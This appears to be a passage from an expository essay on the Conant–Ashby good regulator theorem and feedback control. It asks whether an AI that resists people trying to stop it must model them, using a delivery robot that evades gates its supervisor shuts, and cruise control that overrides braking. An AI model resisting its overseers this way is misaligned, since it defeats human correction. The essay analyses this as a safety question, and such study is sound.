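# The good regulator theorem and whether resisting interference requires modeling the interferer

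## Regulators, disturbances and what it means to model them

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) proved a weaker result than the one stated in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, reported that the paper had over 1,700 citations. The Santa Fe Institute's collection of foundational papers in complexity science devotes a chapter to it, where Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* presents current research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's program.

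The theorem is relevant to AI because an AI system that keeps reaching its goal while people try to stop it is a regulator, and the people are the disturbance. If such a system had to model the people opposing it, inspectors could look inside it for that model as a warning sign. But if the system needs only information about the effects of their actions, it could resist people without representing them.

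### The regulation scheme

A regulator is anything that acts to hold an outcome steady, or within a target range, despite disturbances. A disturbance is any influence that would push the outcome away from where the regulator holds it. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explained both ideas with a two-player game played on a table of letters. Player D, the disturbance, picks a row. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. In Ashby's opening example, R can win every time by playing column β against row 1, α against row 2 and γ against row 3. R needs to see D's move and have the right reply to it, but does not need to know why D made it.

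The same game shows a limit on regulation. Suppose no column contains the same letter twice. If R always plays the same column, the outcomes vary as much as D's moves do. With two columns available, R can at best halve the number of different outcomes, and with three, R can at best cut it to a third. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It concerns how many different responses a regulator needs, not what it must know about the source of the disturbance.

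Conant and Ashby used a fuller scheme with five parts, which they took from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. Z is the set of everything that may happen, and G is the part of Z that counts as good. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of events in the regulator, and S the set of events in the rest of the system. Their example is a hunter firing at a pheasant that flies past. D covers the angle of the bird's approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. S covers the dynamics of bird and gun, R covers what goes on in the hunter's brain, and G is the set of events in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if, for every value of D, the events in R and S combine to give an event in G.

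Regulators can do this with very different amounts of information. Ashby's two extremes are a tortoise's shell and a fencer who fights without armor. The shell reduces bites and blows to negligible disturbances of the tissue beneath it, without registering where they came from. The fencer has to watch the opponent closely and parry each thrust. If either defense works, the vital organs end up much as they would have without an attack. An observer who saw only those organs could not tell which defense had protected them, just as someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like outside. A steady outcome alone is therefore poor evidence of what information the regulator has.

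The information may also reach the regulator by different paths. The hunter can allow for the wind before firing. An ordinary room thermostat measures the room's temperature and never senses the weather outside, as Richard Kennaway objected in a comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

In an example closer to AI, a delivery robot carries a parcel each morning from a depot to a clinic. It can take a north route or a south route, and it arrives on time if its route is open. The robot's supervisor sometimes blocks one route by shutting a gate. In the scheme's terms, D is what the supervisor does, S is the resulting state of the gates, R is the robot's choice of route, Z contains "on time" and "late", and G contains only "on time". The supervisor is an *interferer*, an agent whose actions are the source of a disturbance, and also an *overseer*, because the supervisor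 has authority over the robot.

### Policy, entropy, posterior and regret

A *policy* is the rule a regulator or agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. "Take the south route if the north gate is shut, otherwise take the north route" is a policy. The rule may involve chance, as when the robot tosses a coin whenever both gates are open. Mathematically, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action given each observation. Two robots with quite different software can have the same policy.

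*Entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. Take each outcome's probability p, multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of p, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each side of a fair coin has probability ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so H = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy because only one outcome can occur.

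Conant and Ashby considered scoring a regulator by whether the outcome falls in G, by whether its typical error on some numerical scale is small, or by whether the entropy of Z is small. They chose entropy, partly because it still works when one can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with their example of the species of fish in a trawl. But low entropy means only that the outcome is predictable, not that anybody wanted it. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat reliably brings a room to 350°F. Its entropy is close to zero, so it is a good regulator by this measure, even though the room is uninhabitable.

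A *posterior* is the probability distribution over a hidden state, given what someone or something has observed. Suppose the robot cannot see the gates from the depot but can see whether the supervisor's van is parked outside. If the north gate is shut on eight of every ten mornings when the van is there, the posterior probability that it is shut, given the van, is 0.8. Harwood points out in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the mathematics does not require a mind revising its beliefs, although the word suggests one. The 0.8 depends only on how often the gate is shut when the van is there, so it holds whether or not anything in the robot calculates it.

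*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. If the best available policy would deliver on time on 95 mornings in 100 and the robot manages 90, its regret is five mornings in 100. A robot that is late because both gates were shut has no regret for that morning, since no policy could have done better. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a relative version in *General agents contain world models*. An agent with failure rate δ reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If δ is 0.1 and the best achievable probability is 0.8, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

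### What a regulator may have a model of

Writers on the theorem often switch between asking what a regulator models and asking what "model" means, without saying so. Answering the first question requires separating three kinds of information.

An *effect model* is information about what an interference does to the outcome and which actions offset it. In one of Ashby's exercises, a car's back wheels are skidding. The driver needs to know which way the tail is moving and which way to turn the steering wheel, but not whether ice or spilled oil started the skid, or who spilled the oil. A device's maker can build effect information into it, and that information can be wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The colder the room got, the more the air conditioner would cool it. The delivery robot's effect model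 might be that a shut north gate makes the north route late and that the south route avoids the delay.

A *disturbance model* is information about the pattern of interference over time, whatever its source. A commuter who has learned that the coast road floods at high tide can leave early on days when the tide would block the way. The robot would have a disturbance model if it carried the information that the north gate is usually shut on Tuesdays, or that closures tend to last two days. The model would be just as useful if an automatic timer replaced the supervisor and kept the same schedule.

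An *interferer model* is information about the interferer as an agent, including how it responds, what it knows and what it wants. The fencer who feints to draw a parry relies on a guess about how the opponent will react and what the opponent has noticed. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives an exact version of "how it responds". For every possible sequence of future observations, the model gives the probability of each sequence of actions the agent might take if those observations were fixed. A model of an environment instead fixes the actions and gives the probabilities of the observations. For the supervisor, an interferer model of this kind would give the probability of a closure after anything that might appear on the security cameras, including scenes that have never occurred.

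Such a model would still not determine the supervisor's aims because, as Levine notes, the same behavior fits many pairings of beliefs with goals. Those aims matter a good deal in judging the robot. If the supervisor shuts the north gate because of a chemical spill, a detour by the south route is what the supervisor wants, but if the supervisor shuts it to stop the parcel from going out at all, the same detour defeats that purpose. The robot's policy and its effect model can be identical in both cases.

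The boundary between a disturbance model and an interferer model is not always sharp. The rule "the north gate is shut on the day after the robot uses it" describes how the supervisor responds to the robot, but a floor that needed a day to dry after the robot crossed it would produce the same record of closures. A better sign of an interferer model is that it includes facts about the supervisor that support predictions in new circumstances, for instance that the closures will stop if the cameras fail.

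### What "model" can mean

Conant and Ashby recognized that the word "model" is hard to define. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which everyone would call a model, and moved by small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, a subway map on which only the connections are right, and finally "maps" that only a mathematician could describe. They found no natural point at which things stop being models. They conceded that one might make almost any claim and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". Four senses of the word have since come into use.

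In the weakest sense of "model", which is the one the good regulator theorem uses, a regulator models a system if the system's state determines the regulator's action. A street lamp with a light sensor meets this condition because it is on when it is dark and off when it is light. Harwood objects that a regulator that did the same thing in every state, like a lamp that never goes off, would also meet it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the related objection that a regulator can act as though it had worked out the system's state without having done so and stored the answer.

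An *attributed model* consists of beliefs that an observer can consistently ascribe to a system, whatever happens inside it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a belief as a set of states that the surroundings might be in, with one set for each internal state of the system. The ascription is consistent if, after each action and each sensor reading, the new set includes every state that is still possible. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can consistently ascribe to it a single belief that never changes. A detective is a less trivial example, with a set of suspects that shrinks as clues come in.

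A *recoverable model* is a description of the environment that someone can compute from an agent's policy alone. For example, if a commuter always takes whichever of the bus and the train will arrive sooner, and switches to the train once the bus is more than twelve minutes late, an observer can work out that the train normally takes twelve minutes longer. The observer has to know the commuter's goal, and gets the true figure only if the commuter chooses well. Results of this kind therefore assume a limit on regret. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), for instance, assumes low regret across a large set of changes to the environment. The observer would infer the same twelve minutes whether the commuter had estimated both journey times or was following a rule passed on by a neighbor. Levine likewise points out that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open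 how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

An *internal representation* is a state inside a system that carries information about something and is used in choosing actions. Both halves of the definition matter. A dent in a taxi's bumper carries information about an old collision but does nothing to steer the taxi. The driver's memory that a bridge is closed carries information and also changes the route, and a driver who forgot it would head for the bridge. For the delivery robot the four senses come apart like this:

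| Sense of "model" | What it takes for the robot to have a model of the closures |
|---|---|
| Dependence of action on state | The state of the gates settles which route the robot takes |
| Attributed model | An observer can assign the robot a set of possible gate states at each moment without inconsistency |
| Recoverable model | Someone with access only to the robot's choices, across enough different tasks, can compute how often each gate is shut |
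| Internal representation | Something in the robot's memory differs according to which gate is shut, and altering it changes the route |

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of saying that an organism has a model. The statement may be a way of describing the organism's behavior, or it may be a claim about its internal organization, which needs experimental evidence. What a regulator could contain similarly differs from what it must contain. Engineers have long been able to write an optimal controller as a function of its posterior over hidden states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that this shows a controller can work that way, but leaves open whether any controller has to.

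Any of these senses can go with any of the three things modeled, so "the robot has a model" could mean a dozen different things. Recent writing shows how easily these meanings are confused. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of theories that treat the mind as computation, describes a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature. This is true in a loose sense, since the state of its sensor follows the temperature and works the switch. But room temperature is the outcome, and the thermostat need not contain any information about the weather or the person who keeps opening the window. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates, and adds that this model may have to include social structures and dynamics. This replaces a dependence of action on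 state with a description good enough to predict the effects of interventions, and extends what is modeled to the people around the system. Both steps may be reasonable for the companies and governments that Chin and colleagues have in mind, but each needs its own argument.

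## What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby proved that if a regulator is both "optimal" and "simplest", the state of the system determines what the regulator does. A regulator is "optimal" when it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as any policy could make it. It is "simplest" when it uses no randomness it could drop without loss. In their notation, a mapping h from S to R pairs each state s of the system with a single action h(s). They call a regulator a "model" when its actions are those of the system "as seen through a mapping".

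Readers have had trouble extracting this from the paper. In a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*, the mathematician John Baez described getting stuck on it. He complained that the paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion, and he offered a guess at the core of the theorem instead. The complaint is fair, since the lead-in to the theorem mentions only "very broad conditions" and readers have to collect the specific ones from the proof. When Harwood wrote *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the best existing explainer was 44 pages long.

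### The conditions

The delivery robot can show what the conditions are. Suppose its supervisor leaves both gates open on half of all mornings, shuts the north gate on a quarter of them and shuts the south gate on the remaining quarter. Conant and Ashby assume that the states of the system have probabilities like these, written p(S), and they hold the probabilities fixed while comparing regulators. They also assume that the state and the regulator's action together fix the outcome, which they write as Z = ψ(R, S). For the robot, ψ is a small table:

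| State of the gates | Probability | Robot goes north | Robot goes south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 1/2 | on time | on time |
| North shut | 1/4 | late | on time |
| South shut | 1/4 | on time | late |

Conant and Ashby write a policy as p(R|S), which makes each action depend on the exact state of the system, so the robot must be able to see both gates before it sets off. From p(S), p(R|S) and ψ one can work out the probability of each outcome, and from those the entropy. A robot that always goes north is late on a quarter of mornings:

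H(Z) = ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits

A robot that goes south when the north gate is shut, and north otherwise, is on time every morning. The entropy of the outcome is zero, the lowest possible, so this robot is optimal.

The proof also assumes that all optimal policies produce the same probability distribution over outcomes. Conant and Ashby remark that dropping this assumption would complicate the proof but not affect it in any essential way.

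### One state, one outcome

Most of the proof establishes a lemma that each state of the system leads to only one outcome under an optimal policy. The regulator may take different actions in the same state, but they must all produce the same outcome.

Suppose the robot breaks this rule. When the north gate is shut, it tosses a coin to choose its route, and on all other mornings it goes north. It is then late on one morning in eight, and H(Z) is about 0.544 bits. If it goes south on three out of four of the mornings when the north gate is shut, it is late on one morning in sixteen, and the entropy falls to about 0.337 bits. If it always goes south on those mornings, the entropy is zero, so the coin toss was not optimal.

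The general argument works the same way. Suppose that in some state s a regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Label them so that z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂. Shifting a small amount of probability, Δ, from r₂ to r₁ in that state raises the probability of z₁ by Δ, lowers that of z₂ by Δ, and changes no other outcome's probability. This makes the two probabilities more unequal without changing their sum, which always lowers the entropy, so the original policy cannot have been optimal.

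If the two probabilities start at p₁ and p₂, the entropy changes at the rate log₂((p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)) as Δ grows. Since p₁ is at least as large as p₂, the fraction is below 1 for any positive Δ, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls.

Harwood gives a second argument, which shows why any other possible outcomes do not get in the way. It splits the entropy into three parts:

H(Z) = λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y) + g(λ)

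Here λ is the probability that one of the two outcomes z₁ and z₂ occurs. Z′ is the outcome when one of them occurs, Y is the outcome when neither does, and g(λ) is the entropy of whether one of them occurs. Shifting probability between z₁ and z₂ changes H(Z′) but not λ or Y. H(Z′) is highest when the two outcomes are equally likely and falls as their probabilities move apart. Suppose a courier firm delivers 60% of its parcels on time, delivers 20% late and loses 20%. The entropy is about 1.371 bits. If the firm starts delivering half of the late parcels on time, the entropy drops to about 1.157 bits, even though the firm still loses 20% of its parcels.

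The lemma's argument compares a policy only with an altered version of itself, so it doesn't use the condition that all optimal policies give the outcomes the same probabilities. Conant and Ashby were right that they didn't need that condition. But the shift always makes the more common outcome even more common, whether or not it is the better one. If a robot is late on most mornings, the same step can lower the entropy by making the robot late more often.

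### Removing unnecessary randomness

The lemma still lets a regulator vary its actions when they all lead to the same result. With both gates open, for instance, the robot can toss a coin and be on time either way. To finish the proof, Conant and Ashby pick one of the regulator's actions in each state and give it a probability of 1. The outcome in each state stays the same, and so does H(Z). The regulator now has one action for each state, and this assignment of actions to states is the mapping h.

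"Random" here means only that S does not determine the action. Suppose that when both gates are open, the robot goes north on dry mornings and south on wet ones. This rule involves no chance, but it is still unnecessarily complex in the theorem's sense, because the weather does not affect whether the parcel arrives on time. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a post from August 2022, claims that the theorem holds for every optimal policy, not only the simplest ones. This robot is a counterexample, because it is on time every morning but the gates alone do not determine its route.

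Conant and Ashby acknowledge this limit in their comments on the theorem. They write that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the systems that regulators act on), and that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. The "every" in their title is therefore too strong by their own account.

Conant and Ashby also concluded that a search for the best regulator need only consider mappings from S to R. With three states and two routes, the robot has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such mappings, compared with infinitely many policies that involve chance. Two of the eight get the robot there on time every morning, and they differ only in the route they use when both gates are open.

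### A policy that ignores the gates

Now give the robot two more options. It can take a tunnel that the supervisor never blocks, or it can stay in the depot, in which case the parcel counts as late. The policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Mornings on time | H(Z), in bits | Does the state of the gates settle the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go north | 3/4 | 0.811 | Yes |
| Head for the shut gate; go north if both are open | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
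| Avoid the shut gate; go north if both are open | all | 0 | Yes |
| Avoid the shut gate; toss a coin if both are open | all | 0 | No |
| Always take the tunnel | all | 0 | Yes |
| Always stay in the depot | none | 0 | Yes |

The robot that always takes the tunnel is optimal and uses no randomness, so the theorem applies to it. Its mapping h sends every state of the gates to the same action. By the paper's definition, the robot is therefore a model of the gates and, through them, of what the supervisor does each morning, even though it would behave the same way without any information about either. Harwood declines to call this constant policy a model.

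The converse fails too, because any regulator without randomness is a "model" in the sense that its action is a function of S, however badly it regulates. For example, a robot that heads for whichever gate is shut meets this definition but has the highest entropy in the table.

Part of the trouble is the word "isomorphic", which Conant and Ashby use in their abstract. Mathematicians normally use it for a perfect correspondence that works in both directions. The paper requires only that what the regulator does can be calculated from what the system does. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* points out that a constant function is then "isomorphic" to every function. This looser relation is still transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), although the post says otherwise. But it isn't symmetric. An observer can predict from the state of the gates that the robot will take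 the tunnel, but learns nothing about the gates from seeing the robot take it.

One can measure how much an optimal regulator's action reveals. With the probabilities above, the state of the gates has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Suppose the robot takes the tunnel when both gates are open, the south route when the north gate is shut, and the north route when the south gate is shut. An observer who sees its route knows the state of the gates, so the route carries all 1.5 bits. If the robot goes north whenever it can and south otherwise, the route carries 0.811 bits, because going north is consistent with two states of the gates. If it always takes the tunnel, the route carries no information. All three policies get the robot there on time every morning, and all three count as "simplest" because the theorem's only test of simplicity is the absence of randomness.

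*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* also suggests a clearer way to see when a regulator has to respond to the system at all, which is to list the actions that lead to a good outcome in each state. Without the tunnel, only the south route works when the north gate is shut, and only the north route works when the south gate is shut. No action appears on both lists, so a robot that is always on time must vary its route with the gates. Adding the tunnel puts one action on every list, so the robot can always take the tunnel and still be on time. Whether a good regulator has to respond to the disturbance therefore depends on the actions available to it, which the theorem leaves out.

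Even where the robot must respond, an effect model is enough, because avoiding the shut gate gives zero entropy whatever the supervisor's habits, beliefs or aims.

Harwood concludes that the result is best read as a neat theorem about random variables and entropy that shows little about models. Harwood allows that it gives at most a necessary condition for modeling, not a sufficient one. Wentworth makes the same complaint using the opposite extreme from the constant regulator, a regulator that copies the system's state to its output. Its output is a function of the state, but nobody would say that the regulator had built a model to produce it. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* goes further and treats the result as trivial, a view of the original theorem that Wentworth endorsed in a comment there.

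The theorem also assumes that p(S) does not depend on the regulator's policy, which can fail when the disturbance comes from a person. Conant and Ashby call S the regulator's "opponent", but they model it as a lottery with fixed odds. They allow the odds to drift slowly, in which case h may have to change with them. The theorem covers a supervisor who shuts gates on a routine, but not one who tries to outwit the robot by noticing that it uses the tunnel and blocking it, because a change in the robot's policy would then change p(S).

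### What the regulator can see

Wentworth's other main objection is that the paper switches problems partway through. It first describes a regulator that must act on some input, but the proof deals with a regulator that responds to S itself. Conant and Ashby presented the absence of inputs from their proof as a sign of generality, since it let them apply the theorem both to regulators that sense a disturbance directly and to those that sense only its effects. But the lemma requires that the regulator can choose its actions separately for each state, and a regulator with partial information cannot do this.

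The lemma can fail when the robot has its two original routes but cannot see the gates. It sees only whether the supervisor's van is outside, and the van is there exactly when one gate is shut, whichever gate it is. On those mornings each route is open half the time. Whatever the robot does, it is late on a quarter of all mornings, so every policy gives 0.811 bits and every policy is optimal, including tossing a coin whenever the van is there. But under the coin-toss policy, the single state "north gate shut" sometimes leads to a punctual parcel and sometimes to a late one, which the lemma says cannot happen under an optimal policy. The repair used in the proof is to go south more often when the north gate is shut. This robot cannot do that without also going south more often when the south gate is shut, so the gain and the loss would cancel.

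Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby had in mind a regulator whose inputs are rich enough to work out S exactly. The proof works on that reading, but it shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that works out S and then acts on it. For example, one robot might have a stored table that gives a route for every possible camera image of the gates. Another might label each image "north shut", "south shut" or "both open", and then look up a route for the label. If the two robots always choose the same routes, the theorem applies equally to both. Wentworth later proved a different theorem, which gives conditions under which a regulator must store information about the state.

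### Low entropy and good outcomes

The policy in the last row of the table is the hardest to call "good". A robot that never leaves the depot gets a perfect score, like the thermostat that holds a room at 350°F, so the measure cannot distinguish it from a robot that always gets past its supervisor. This policy also breaks the condition that all optimal policies give the outcomes the same probabilities, though as noted the proof does not need that condition.

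One commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* called this a serious flaw, saying the paper introduces regulation in terms of good outcomes and then switches to entropy. The commenter imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tried to keep them clean would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so the state of the streets would be hard to predict. A regulator that did nothing would leave the streets predictably dirty, and would count as better by the entropy standard.

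The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose that both gates are shut on three mornings in four, that one route is open on the fourth, and that there is no tunnel. A robot that delivers whenever it can is on time on a quarter of mornings, so its outcomes have an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the robot stays in the depot, it never delivers and the entropy is zero. By the theorem's standard of success, giving up is therefore better than delivering.

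Conant and Ashby had defended entropy partly by arguing that, for outcomes on a numerical scale, it tends to agree with the typical size of the error. They noted that both are zero if the outcome is perfectly constant. That is true if one measures error from the average outcome, but not if one measures it from a target, such as delivering parcels by nine o'clock. Another commenter in the thread defended them by pointing out that by a "good" regulator they meant one that keeps the outcome regular, and that they never claimed this was the same as making it desirable. That reading of their definition is correct, but it also means that the theorem cannot by itself support conclusions about regulators that achieve a goal.

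Wentworth gave a more ambitious reply in the same discussion, that one can turn a problem about expected utility into a problem about entropy. Expected utility is the average of a numerical score for each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. One first subtracts a constant from every score to make them all negative, then attaches coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse ones. An outcome that scores −1 gets one fair flip and one that scores −2 gets two, with a biased coin to make up any fraction. The regulator must then minimize the entropy of the record of flips, which it seems to do by avoiding bad outcomes.

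A further commenter spotted a gap in this. The record of flips varies partly because the coins are random and partly because the number of flips depends on which outcome occurred. If Z′ is the record, then

H(Z′) = H(Z) + H(Z′|Z)

and only H(Z′|Z), the entropy that remains once the outcome is known, tracks expected utility. The extra H(Z) can reverse the choice. On the route where both gates are usually shut, score a punctual parcel −1 and a late one −2. The robot that delivers when it can has an expected utility of −1.75, and the one that stays in the depot has −2, so delivering is better. But the record of flips has an entropy of 1.75 + 0.811, or about 2.56 bits, for the robot that delivers and only 2 bits for the one that stays. Minimizing entropy still keeps the robot in the depot.

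The commenter's correction is to adjust the entropy attached to each outcome by the logarithm of that outcome's probability. An outcome z with utility U(z) now gets −U′(z) bits of coin flips, where

U′(z) = mU(z) − log₂ p(z) + c

and m and c are constants, with m positive. The average of −log₂ p(z) is H(Z), which cancels the unwanted term and leaves −H(Z′) = mE[U] + c, where E[U] is the expected utility. Minimizing the entropy of the record then does maximize expected utility. With m = 1 and c = −1, the robot that delivers gets 2.75 bits and the one that stays gets 3, which is the right order.

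The corrected version has its own problems. The number of flips attached to an outcome depends on how probable that outcome is, and therefore on the policy being evaluated. Since no outcome can have a negative number of flips, the formula breaks down for policies that make some outcome extremely rare, unless one chooses c with those policies in mind. The coin flips also make the final record random even when R and S are both fixed, whereas the 1970 proof requires R and S to determine the outcome. Wentworth accepted that the original proof does not work with the construction. The exchange shows that the two kinds of problem are more closely related than they look, but it does not make the theorem valid as a statement about regulators that achieve good results.

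### The claims about designers and brains

Conant and Ashby drew far broader conclusions than a mapping from states to actions can support. They wrote that the theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". In their view, a designer of an air traffic control system could start by modeling the traffic without worrying that the work might be pointless. They also argued that if nobody had deliberately built a model into a successful regulator, one must have developed as the regulator improved.

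Conant and Ashby state in their abstract, as a corollary of the theorem, that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival. They compared the study of the brain to that of the heart. Two centuries earlier, they wrote, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right, while modern hydraulic engineers know what a pump ought to do and can measure how well a heart does it. They hoped the theorem would supply a similar standard for brains and provide the basis for a "theoretical neurology".

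The proof does not establish that. It compares finished policies and does not cover learning. It also applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal, which no animal is. Suppose the robot normally avoids the shut gate but goes north by mistake on one in a hundred of the mornings when the north gate is shut. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.025 bits, which is very good regulation, but the theorem does not apply to it. "Survival" also brings back the problem with entropy, since an animal that is certain to die has as predictable a future as one that is certain to live. Brains may well build models of their surroundings, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than this theorem.

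Other writers have extended the claim from the environment to other people. Another commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* recalled that Frith and Metzinger had cited the theorem to argue that someone who tries to avoid social punishment is trying to regulate how society behaves, and so must internalize a model of society's preferences. The commenter found some form of the argument plausible, but doubted that it depended much on the theorem's mathematics. That doubt is justified, because a person who never leaves the house may avoid punishment as reliably as the robot in the tunnel avoids the gates, and by the 1970 definition that person would already be a model of society.

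## Feedback control: cancelling a disturbance without knowing its source

A thermostat is the obvious counterexample to the idea that regulators need models. In the comments under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader objected that a thermostat "actually regulates" a room without modeling or learning anything, and that the good regulator theorem leaves out thermostats and the rest of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such devices. A thermostat differs from the regulator in the theorem's setup because it acts repeatedly and senses only the outcome, which the theorem's regulator never senses.

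Harwood replied that the theorem describes a toy model, which is interesting for understanding agents but probably useless for most practical control problems. For systems that run continuously over time, Harwood recommended the internal model principle instead.

Conant and Ashby called responding to errors "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because the error has to occur before the device can respond. In their example, a center in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. They concluded that a regulator controlled by error can never bring the entropy of the outcome to zero, and they concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of the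 error.

### A constant push

Suppose the delivery robot has a motor controller that holds its speed at a set value. Let x be the robot's speed above that value, in centimeters per second. Let u be the extra push from the motor, and d any push from outside. The speed changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + d

The −x term is drag, which pulls the speed back toward the set value. If someone gives the robot a constant push of d = 10 and the motor doesn't respond, the robot speeds up until x = 10, where drag balances the push.

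The simplest response is *proportional control*, in which the motor pushes back in proportion to the current error. With u = −9x, the equation becomes x′ = −10x + 10, and the speed settles at x = 1. This removes nine-tenths of the error but can't remove the rest, because the motor pushes back only while there is an error. Multiplying the error by 99 would bring x down to 0.1, but no finite multiplier would bring it to zero.

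*Integral control* responds to the running total of the error, z, so z′ = x. Let u = −10z. While the robot is too fast, z keeps growing and the motor pushes back harder. The total stops changing only when x = 0, and the forces then balance only if 10z = 10, so z settles at 1. The robot returns to exactly its set speed while the person is still leaning on it.

Before settling, the speed rises to about 2.5 above the set value, then swings back and forth about once every two seconds, with the swings halving in size about every 1.4 seconds. Conant and Ashby were therefore right about the first few seconds but wrong about the settled speed, since x returns to zero after a constant push of any size. If the settled speed is counted as the outcome, its entropy is zero.

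A robot that sensed the cause would have a different weakness, because it would depend on its sensor. With a pressure sensor on its back, it could set u to minus the measured push and avoid any error. But if the sensor read 10% low, the motor would supply only nine units of force and the robot would stay at x = 1. If the extra push came from a slope, which the sensor cannot detect, the motor would correct none of the error. Integral control corrects the error in both cases, and it still works when the robot is worn out. If the drag doubled and the motor lost half its strength, the speed would still settle at x = 0, with z at 2 instead of 1.

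The number z is an internal representation in the sense used here, because it carries information about the push and sets the motor's force. But it carries only the amount of the push, so the robot stores z = 1 whether a person, a slope or a tailwind supplies the ten units. The rest of the robot's effect model is in its wiring, mainly in the minus sign in u = −10z. With a plus sign, the error would grow almost fifteenfold every second.

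Integral control can also resist a person. In his post *Without models*, Kennaway considers a car whose cruise control fails to switch off when the driver brakes. As the driver gently presses the brake, the accelerator pedal goes down and the speed stays the same, "until something breaks". The cruise control offsets the braking force as it would any other force, without a model of the driver.

Some of Kennaway's readers argued that such devices do have models. One proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if knowing the controller's state makes the environment quicker to describe. Kennaway replied that one could call the bending metal strip in a thermostat a trivial model of temperature, but that a thermometer has the same strip and controls nothing. He reserved "model" for signals that relate to one another in the same way as the things they stand for. The dispute is mostly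 about what "model" means, and under either definition the cruise control has no model of the driver's aims or of how the driver will react.

Another reader argued that a thermostat works only because a designer with a model chose its rules. Kennaway agreed that the designer had a model, but said that the thermostat doesn't contain it.

### Integral control in bacteria

Integral control also exists in living things, which had no designer. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, sensing whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling as it swims. If the concentration jumps and then stays constant, the activity of the bacterium's signaling system changes and then returns to its earlier level. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, traced this return to integral feedback. Barkai, Alon,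 Surette and Leibler had earlier found, through theory and experiments, that the return remains precise despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved and the speed of their reactions. The worn-out robot shows the same tolerance. Yi's coauthor John Doyle told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof that this kind of precise adaptation requires integral feedback is "an old theorem in control theory".

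In the bacterium, chemical tags called methyl groups act as z. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes how one enzyme adds the tags to the cell's receptors and another removes them, and how the two enzymes together form the integral controller. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains more generally how a molecule can add up an error. Suppose the output controls how fast the cell makes the molecule, while the cell breaks it down at a constant rate. The amount of the molecule then rises when the output is above a certain level and falls when the output is below it, so the amount reflects a running total of the difference between the output and that level.

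A full return is guaranteed only when the input is constant, which is rare for a swimming cell. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each turn the cell makes changes what it senses next, which can keep its signaling system away from its resting state. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close may be good enough for a living cell. Either way, the methyl groups track the background level of a chemical and carry no information about its source.

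### A push that comes and goes

Integral control can make things worse when the push varies. Suppose someone alternately pushes and pulls the robot, so that d follows a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second. One full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. The robot's speed then swings at the same frequency, and the size of its swing, as a fraction of the size of the push, is

ω / √((10 − ω²)² + ω²)

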